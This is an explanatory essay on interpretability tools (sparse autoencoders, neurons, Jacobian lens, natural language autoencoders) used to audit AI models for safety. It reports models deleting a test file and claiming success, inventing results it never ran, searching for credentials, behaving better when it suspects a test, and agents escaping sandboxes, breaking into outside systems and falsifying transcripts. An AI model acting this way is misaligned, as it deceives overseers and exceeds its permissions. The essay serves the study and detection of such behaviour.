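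Anthropic chose both transcripts because it already knew the behaviour was bad. People then chose which active latents to show. A long transcript activates many latents, and some will have sinister labels even when nothing is wrong. The card shows top-activating texts for the latents it discusses, so readers can partly check the labels, but it does not show how often the same latents activate in sessions where nothing is wrong. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

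### A warning latent that stopped the act

Strengthening OpenAI's toxic persona latent made bad behavior more likely, as one would expect. But the Mythos Preview team often found that strengthening a latent for a bad action made the action less likely.

It resumed the session in which the model had searched for credentials, while steering the model with the "unsafe and risky code" latent. Strengthening the latent greatly reduced the searching, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but because the model no longer considered looking for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means.

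Anthropic thinks that such latents represent both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it. A little more of the latent brings the idea to mind, and a lot more triggers a refusal. As a rough formula:

chance of the act = chance of considering it × (1 − chance of refusing)

Some invented figures show how the two effects can combine.

| Steering | Considers it | Then refuses | Does it |
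|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly weakened | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| None | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Slightly strengthened | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Strongly strengthened | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The team saw this rise and fall in some other settings. In the credentials session, refusals increased so early that even moderate strengthening reduced the searching.

To support its explanation, the team compared the latent's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors all represented negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarities were small, at 0.13 for the top three, although two random directions in a large model would usually be much less similar. The model's refusals are stronger evidence because they include an explicit objection.

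An inspector who tried only strong positive steering would conclude that this latent prevents risky actions, while one who only weakened it would conclude that it causes them. A developer who switched it off to make a model safer could therefore remove a warning against risky actions as well as an inclination toward them. The effect needs testing in both directions, at several strengths and in more than one situation.

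The team also tested what drives destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. It cut real transcripts off just before the damage and had the model continue many times from that point. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or persona vectors such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts.

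The candidates in this experiment included SAE latents, but the three groups with reliable effects consisted of emotion and persona vectors. This agrees with the earlier task comparisons, where such directions often did at least as well as latents.

### Changes that the latents did not explain

Knowing which latents are active during a bad action does not explain how the model came to behave that way. To test whether post-training was responsible, the team collected transcripts with various kinds of misbehaviour, cut each one off just before the misbehaviour happened, and had both the base model and the finished model continue from there.

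The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but was slightly less likely to deceive or do damage. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from post-trained models and may already have contained hints of misbehaviour that the base model could continue.

The team then tried to trace these changes to particular latents and largely failed. A change in a latent's activity can explain a change in behaviour if the latent has the same effect throughout training, but the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training. The team also found no clear correlation between how strongly a latent affected behaviour and how much its activity had changed.

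OpenAI's search for persona latents started from shifts in latent activity and worked well, but the fine-tuning it examined was short and narrow. Post-training covers many tasks and changes many things at once, so ranking latents by how much their activity changed may provide little information about any one fault.

The team also tried a much simpler method. They searched the training data for phrases or commands typical of the unwanted behaviour, and in some cases found examples that had rewarded something very similar. Anthropic suspects that at least some of the misbehaviour came directly from such examples rather than from a more general internal change. A developer who has the training data should probably run this search before training an SAE.

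### Long transcripts and turn-averaged SAEs

Screening and case studies get harder as transcripts get longer. With 50 active latents per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 values, and an agent can write many such replies in one session. Many of the latents concern grammar or particular words and don't help an inspector assess safety.

Recording only a latent's highest value in each transcript, as the Mythos Preview team did, shortens the list but makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. Suppose a latent exceeds its threshold in 1% of 1,000-token transcripts. If separate 1,000-token stretches behave independently, the latent will exceed the threshold somewhere in a 100,000-token transcript with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fair threshold therefore has to account for transcript length.

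Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an alternative by Der, Kamath and Thompson, the *turn-averaged SAE*. A turn is one complete message from the user or the model. The researchers average the residual stream over all n tokens of a turn:

average activation = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

They then train the SAE to reconstruct this average. If the SAE has 50 active latents, it represents the whole reply with 50 values, however long the reply is.

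They trained a turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using a large public collection of chats. In one chat, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an inspector would want to know.

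Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of latents on two tests.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Turn-averaged SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right turn out of ten from its active latents | 95% | 74% |
| Whose latents the judge preferred as a full description of the turn | 23% | 77% |

Ordinary latents do better on the first test because they often contain particular words or phrases from the turn, which help identify a text but are less informative about what happened in it. The second test measures preference, and a judge may prefer a description that sounds more meaningful even if it is less accurate.

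Averaging could also hide the events that matter most in a safety investigation. If a concept adds 5 units along some direction on 10 tokens and nothing on the other 990, it contributes 0.05 to the average. Averaged latents would still capture an agent's general attitude, but they might miss a brief act of concealment in a long turn. The researchers report that the latents' quality held up on turns 150 times longer than the average in training, though this does not test whether they detect brief events. An inspector could use the averaged latents to choose transcripts and the ordinary ones to find the critical passage. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

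### Written descriptions take over

The Mythos Preview team had already run into another limit of SAEs, which was that the dictionary might not contain the concept it needed.

In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A latent for self-aware rule-breaking fired as it did this. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions also referred to a grader who might penalize the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its text, and the team found no latent for grading.

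Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because its descriptions referred to grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. This is a reasonable guess, but a verbalizer can also produce false details. The task's instructions included a reward for passing the tests, so the descriptions of grading could partly reflect the prompt. The team did not test whether awareness of grading affected what the model did.

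Written descriptions have since become more prominent in Anthropic's audits. The company used both methods on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It says it used contrasting prompts to find groups of relevant latents for that model's system card. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in the model's pre-release audit. An NLA pairs a verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, with a second model that rebuilds the activation from that description.

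The system card for Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. According to a summary by the company Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in the riskiest coding environments contained hidden awareness of being graded, which was almost always visible only through interpretability tools. This awareness didn't affect the code itself, but it did affect how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more.

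The white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses an NLA and no SAE latents. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript with the NLA and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote or goes beyond what it did. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups. Anthropic had used the same procedure for Claude Opus 5.

In one group of cases, the model represented a user as having approved an action when the user had not. In another, it presented something as fact while representing it as made up. For example, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. The NLA's description at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

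A reader could have worked out that the result was false, since the session contained no tool for running a simulation. The NLA adds evidence that the model represented the result as false, which would make it more like a lie than a mistake. But the verbalizer may have inferred that the result was false from information about the session in the activation. Anthropic did not regard any of the groups as a sign of significant misalignment.

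An investigator would understandably prefer a sentence to a list of 50 labels. But behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts in this analysis, so the findings do not show how often the same descriptions would appear in ordinary sessions.

### Whether a model knows that it is being tested

A developer's safety tests are less informative if the model recognizes them and behaves better than usual. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, is easy to spot when the model writes that it suspects a test. When it doesn't, developers can use white-box tools to look for signs of awareness.

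For Mythos Preview, the team examined audits in which another AI system plays a user and puts the model in tempting or difficult situations. It left out scenarios that mentioned testing. It applied the verbalizer to the token just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write next, and had a language model grade the resulting descriptions.

| Evidence in the model's turns | Share |
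|---|---|
| No evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken | 7.6% |

In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for a fictional illegal marketplace and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium for a user. In its reasoning, the model treated the danger as real, but the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

As a control, the team also ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions, and it flagged unspoken evaluation awareness in only seven, or roughly 0.3%. This is the closest thing to a false-alarm rate that the card reports for any tool. It applies only to ordinary coding, and Anthropic notes that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms. A probe trained to detect evaluation awareness was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's, so it is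 hard to say how accurate the 7.6% figure is.

To test whether the awareness affected the model's behaviour, the team steered an early version away from directions that represented being tested, being monitored, and acting differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

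This suggests that evaluation awareness had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. As a control, the team steered with directions from neutral sentences, such as ones about trains arriving and leaving, and found smaller effects or none. But the directions from texts about tests and monitoring may also capture general caution, so steering away from them could weaken refusals even if recognizing a test had no effect on the model's behavior. A more demanding control would have used directions from texts about caution that do not mention testing.

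Evaluation awareness has become more common in later models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence linked the awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

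| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a share of individual turns, because one turn is enough to give a whole transcript a high score.

As cheema complains, the 43% figure does not show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppose the audits find misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts. If awareness makes no difference, the rate is 2% whether or not the model suspects a test. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 57% of transcripts, where the rate is 2/0.57, or about 3.5%. The true rate could be well above 3.5% if the model mostly recognizes the tests most likely to make it misbehave.

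*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that measured, without looking at a model's internals, the effect of telling it about a test. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather obvious trap, but the experiment measured a change in behaviour directly, which counting internal signs cannot do.

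### New priorities at Anthropic and practice elsewhere

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. SAEs and attribution graphs came out of that programme. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize, at several levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

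One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes tools for inspecting a model's internals more necessary, but it is not a reason to prefer SAEs to NLAs or probes.

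Another reason is to investigate real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. It found no others of similar severity. Text searches and a language model handled this search, so internal tools are more likely to help explain why the models acted as they did.

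In most of these investigations, Anthropic chose the transcripts, trained the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to publish about its own product. Outsiders cannot rerun an SAE on Claude because they do not have its weights, but they can investigate its behaviour. After Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, an independent report appeared alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

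Other laboratories have published less about using SAEs on production models. OpenAI studied its persona latents in versions of GPT-4o that it had deliberately misaligned, and the Qwen team's examples come from its open models.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

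*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's contains the words "activation" or "interpretability". The published account rests largely on what the agents wrote, though someone at OpenAI may have examined the model's internals. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. METR could not question the main model afterwards, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either.

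## Measurements of two rivals: single neurons and written explanations

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a direct comparison of SAE latents with the written descriptions that NLAs produce. In the autumn of 2026, two other groups reported that MLP neurons, which SAEs were meant to replace, were much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

### Gated neurons and what they add

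A simple neuron computes one weighted sum and sets negative results to zero. In most current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first sum, g · x, is the gate. The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so a very negative gate keeps the neuron's activation near zero. The second sum can have either sign. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed direction w to the residual stream.

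Suppose the gate is 3, which SiLU turns into about 2.9. The neuron then adds 5.7w if the second sum is 2 and −5.7w if it is −2. With a gate of −3, the neuron would add or subtract only about 0.3w. One neuron can therefore push the stream in two opposite directions, and each sign is called a *pole*. An inspector who collects only the largest positive activations will miss what the neuron does at its negative pole.

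*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about John the Evangelist. Its output is "John" in both cases, although the unrelated topics make it look polysemantic. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

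Shone and Dunlap read output directions with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, one nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer's activation changes, and averages the response over many positions and texts to get a matrix J for that layer. If U is the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, the lens gives an activation h the scores UJh, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The older logit lens uses Uh, as if the later layers changed nothing. In the J-lens, some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described the *J++ lens*, which groups the activations at each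 layer into clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also changes how gradients are computed and filters out spurious tokens, but the result is still one matrix per layer. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

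### The argument that networks are already clean

The broadest argument for neurons comes from Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026. Nick Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find some of the early evidence for superposition, which the essay now rejects. The argument begins with image models:

1. The original example of superposition was a circuit in the image model InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the car there. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of this kind.
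2. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were.
3. If a lack of space forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, smaller networks should mix more of them. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger model had several for particular kinds.
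4. Much of what still looks polysemantic comes from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron grows from one job into related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The third step is the most direct test, but it concerns image models. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of its neuron poles seemed to have one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

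These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, the weaker activations of a neuron for the Titanic include other voyages and steam engines. Some of that neuron's activations seemed unrelated but turned out to predict the word "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only earlier text. Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles, even though an inspector who treats it as one unit has two jobs to explain.

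Africa (2026), summarizing the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, lists the finding that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that holds generally, an SAE trained on an MLP adds little except a shorter list. SAEs on the residual stream would not be redundant in the same way, because the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. An inspector using neurons instead would have to look at those that write to the stream, and would miss what the attention blocks add.

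### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first tested how many activations the model needs. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and switched off the other 92.2%. The model's average loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its values above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

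They then traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped these circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were truly polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

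| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Switch the neuron off, then replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be undone |
| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% figure comes from the least demanding test. Random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron, so the description "US states" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado". Zhang and Wang found this weakness in many label tests for SAEs. The other two results are more convincing, because a description has to be fairly exact to predict the activation on each token or to produce a record activation. But these tests mostly concern strong activations, and a description could pass all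 three without covering a rare mode.

### Detection, steering and audits with neurons

A readable neuron may still not be useful to an inspector. Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined both readability and usefulness in a pair of posts. In the first, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, since a neuron can add the same thing in different contexts, or different things at different times. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

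The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to find neurons for a given concept from their most activating passages, descriptions and J-lens readouts. Neither method needs labelled examples or a new dictionary. In open models, the selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with the earlier comparisons between SAE latents and probes, in which a method fitted to the concept usually did better.

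The neurons' output directions did about as well as trained methods for steering. A developer who has a model's weights can use its neurons even if nobody has trained an SAE for that model.

Neurons also make it easier to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. A crosscoder can wrongly represent a shared concept as new, but neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is in the same place in both versions, so an inspector can compare its weights directly. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had planted backdoors, emergent misalignment or *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that detect it from the weights. Fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had from the original training.

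The same comparison exposed a problem with *unlearning*, training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that were supposed to have forgotten material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An ordinary accuracy test cannot easily distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, because the model gives wrong answers either way.

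### Objections to the neuron results

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were *dense*, meaning they have no separate experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

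| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. Gemma 3 27B needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, averaged over its 62 layers, while a *Qwen-Scope* SAE represents a token at one layer with 50 or 100 latents. The comparison is rough, because an SAE's reconstruction also loses information and the two losses may differ. Even so, it favours SAEs for an inspector who wants a short summary of what is active on a token.

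Neurons may be more useful to an inspector who wants to explain only one answer. Arora and colleagues built a gradient-based method that traces circuits directly through neurons, without transcoders, and found that neurons are as sparse as SAEs. This is compatible with the large counts above, because a particular answer may depend on only a few of the neurons that the model needs to predict text in general.

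Goodfire's choice of model also made neurons look sparser. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, up from 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Expert neurons can also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. It also has not tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

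Another objection concerns the text used to test descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of neurons should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, since that is where unexpected behaviour appears. The post suggests testing descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, odd tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an inspector should learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt. A description of the Colorado neuron will often fail this standard, because the inspector can already see the word "Colorado" in the prompt.

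It is also unclear how far readable neurons explain complex behaviour. Even to make a model get a single fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts. A plan to mislead a grader probably involves more neurons, spread over many tokens and connected by attention. An inspector could have an accurate description of each neuron and still not see the plan. Africa calls it highly speculative that neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, which is the most optimistic reading of Cammarata's essay.

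### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

An NLA avoids the problem of combining thousands of units by describing the whole activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one as follows:

1. They make two copies of the language model they want to inspect. One becomes the verbalizer and the other the *reconstructor*, which they cut off at the layer where the activation comes from.
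2. They give both copies a rough start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
3. They take new activations and have the verbalizer describe each one. The activation goes into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token.
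4. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation.
5. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error. They also train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to a smaller error and a penalty that helps keep the text readable.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 with new activations.

If h is the activation, z the description and R the reconstructor, the verbalizer's basic reward is:

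reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. The score is about 0.3–0.4 after the rough start and 0.6–0.8 at the end. For comparison, the fully trained SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.85. A description therefore leaves out quite a lot, although the models and setups differ.

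The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry information that no person would notice. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. Some early runs without the rough start had produced garbled text even as their scores improved.

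### False statements and how to check them

NLAs often make false claims about the text the model has just read. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names, details and quotations. True statements are also more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and check the details against the text.

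As reconstruction improved during training, the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. Removing a false but related statement hurt the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. A false statement can evidently help the reconstructor, for instance if it names the wrong Korean king from the right dynasty.

An inspector can catch these errors because the text is available. When the NLA describes the model's intentions, there is no text to check against, so the description needs other evidence. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected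 that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

In another case, the model worked out that the answer to a sum was 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this hypothesis with sparse latents for numbers ending in 91.

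Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 tended to end a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with words such as "carrots" and "habit". They turned both versions back into activations and steered with the difference Δ:

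h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The result shows that the reconstructed direction can affect the rhyme, but the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. When the prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, the model usually gave an even number even though the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did.

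The researchers used a similar approach for evaluation awareness, since nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model toward representations of being tested, and generally fell when they steered it away or made the prompts more realistic.

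This supports using the measure to compare one test with another. The percentages mean less on their own, because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The measure can also miss real awareness. In a blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA measure flagged, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually included none from the relevant sentence.

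### NLAs and SAEs on the same audit

The most direct comparison with SAEs used a model with reward-model sycophancy, the hidden objective from the blind audit of 2025. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. An investigator running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The investigator succeeded if it found that the model had learned about these biases and that they explained its odd behaviour.

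Without access to the training data, investigators with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs. Those without one succeeded in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They revealed latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the quirks. In a typical successful run with an NLA, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found this described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias.

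This result does not show that the concept was easier to read from the activations with an NLA than with an SAE. The researchers trained both tools on general text without the synthetic documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the sycophantic model, so its weights already contained knowledge from those documents. The SAE had to learn its concepts from scratch. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, investigators did succeed with an SAE whose training text included the documents. The comparison is still a fair test of usefulness, because an auditor of a real model could give an NLA the same advantage.

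The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The graders' rules may also have helped the NLA slightly, since the researchers had changed them to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

A success rate of 12–15% is still low. If an auditor ran ten independent investigations with a 13% chance each, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. The auditor would then have to tell the correct report from as many as nine wrong ones. When investigators could search only the original training text, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of quirks that investigators found.

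### What a written description costs

Training an NLA requires reinforcement learning on two language models. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that transcript length roughly the practical limit for a full reading, and many transcripts in real audits are longer. An SAE or a probe needs only a few matrix operations per token, so developers could more plausibly run one throughout a model's training.

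The verbalizer's ability also creates a risk, because a language model can draw its own conclusions from an activation and present them as the inspected model's thoughts. An SAE or a probe has less room to invent things because it performs a simple calculation. An inspector also cannot tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence. But a verbalizer may be able to use information that a linear method cannot reach. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether a verbalizer would detect things that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor.

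| Method | What it must be trained on | What it gives the inspector | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Many activations, without labels | A short list of active latents, which need labels | Concepts may be missing, absorbed or mislabelled |
| Single neuron | Nothing, though descriptions need a large sample of text | A signed activation and a fixed output direction | Behaviour may depend on thousands of neurons, weak activations or attention |
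| Probe | Labelled examples of a chosen concept | A score for that concept | It may learn an accidental difference, or information the model does not use |
| Jacobian lens | No labels, but gradients averaged over many texts | A ranked list of tokens | Noisy gradients distort it, and a complex idea may not fit into single tokens |
| NLA | Many activations, plus another model's guesses for the rough start | A few short paragraphs of text | It can invent details or add its own inferences |

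## Use by application developers: reported cases, costs and access

Analysis with SAEs, neurons, probes, the Jacobian lens or NLAs requires access to a model's activations, which most companies that build on language models never see. To work with latents, these companies have to run a model with open weights, get the provider's help, or add a second model whose activations they can read.

### Who can see the activations

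No provider appears to sell access to the latents of a closed frontier model. According to Lindsey, Anthropic wants to use interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens in deployment as well as in training. Developers who pay to use Claude could benefit from this without seeing the latents, but Anthropic would decide what counts as a problem and whether to tell them.

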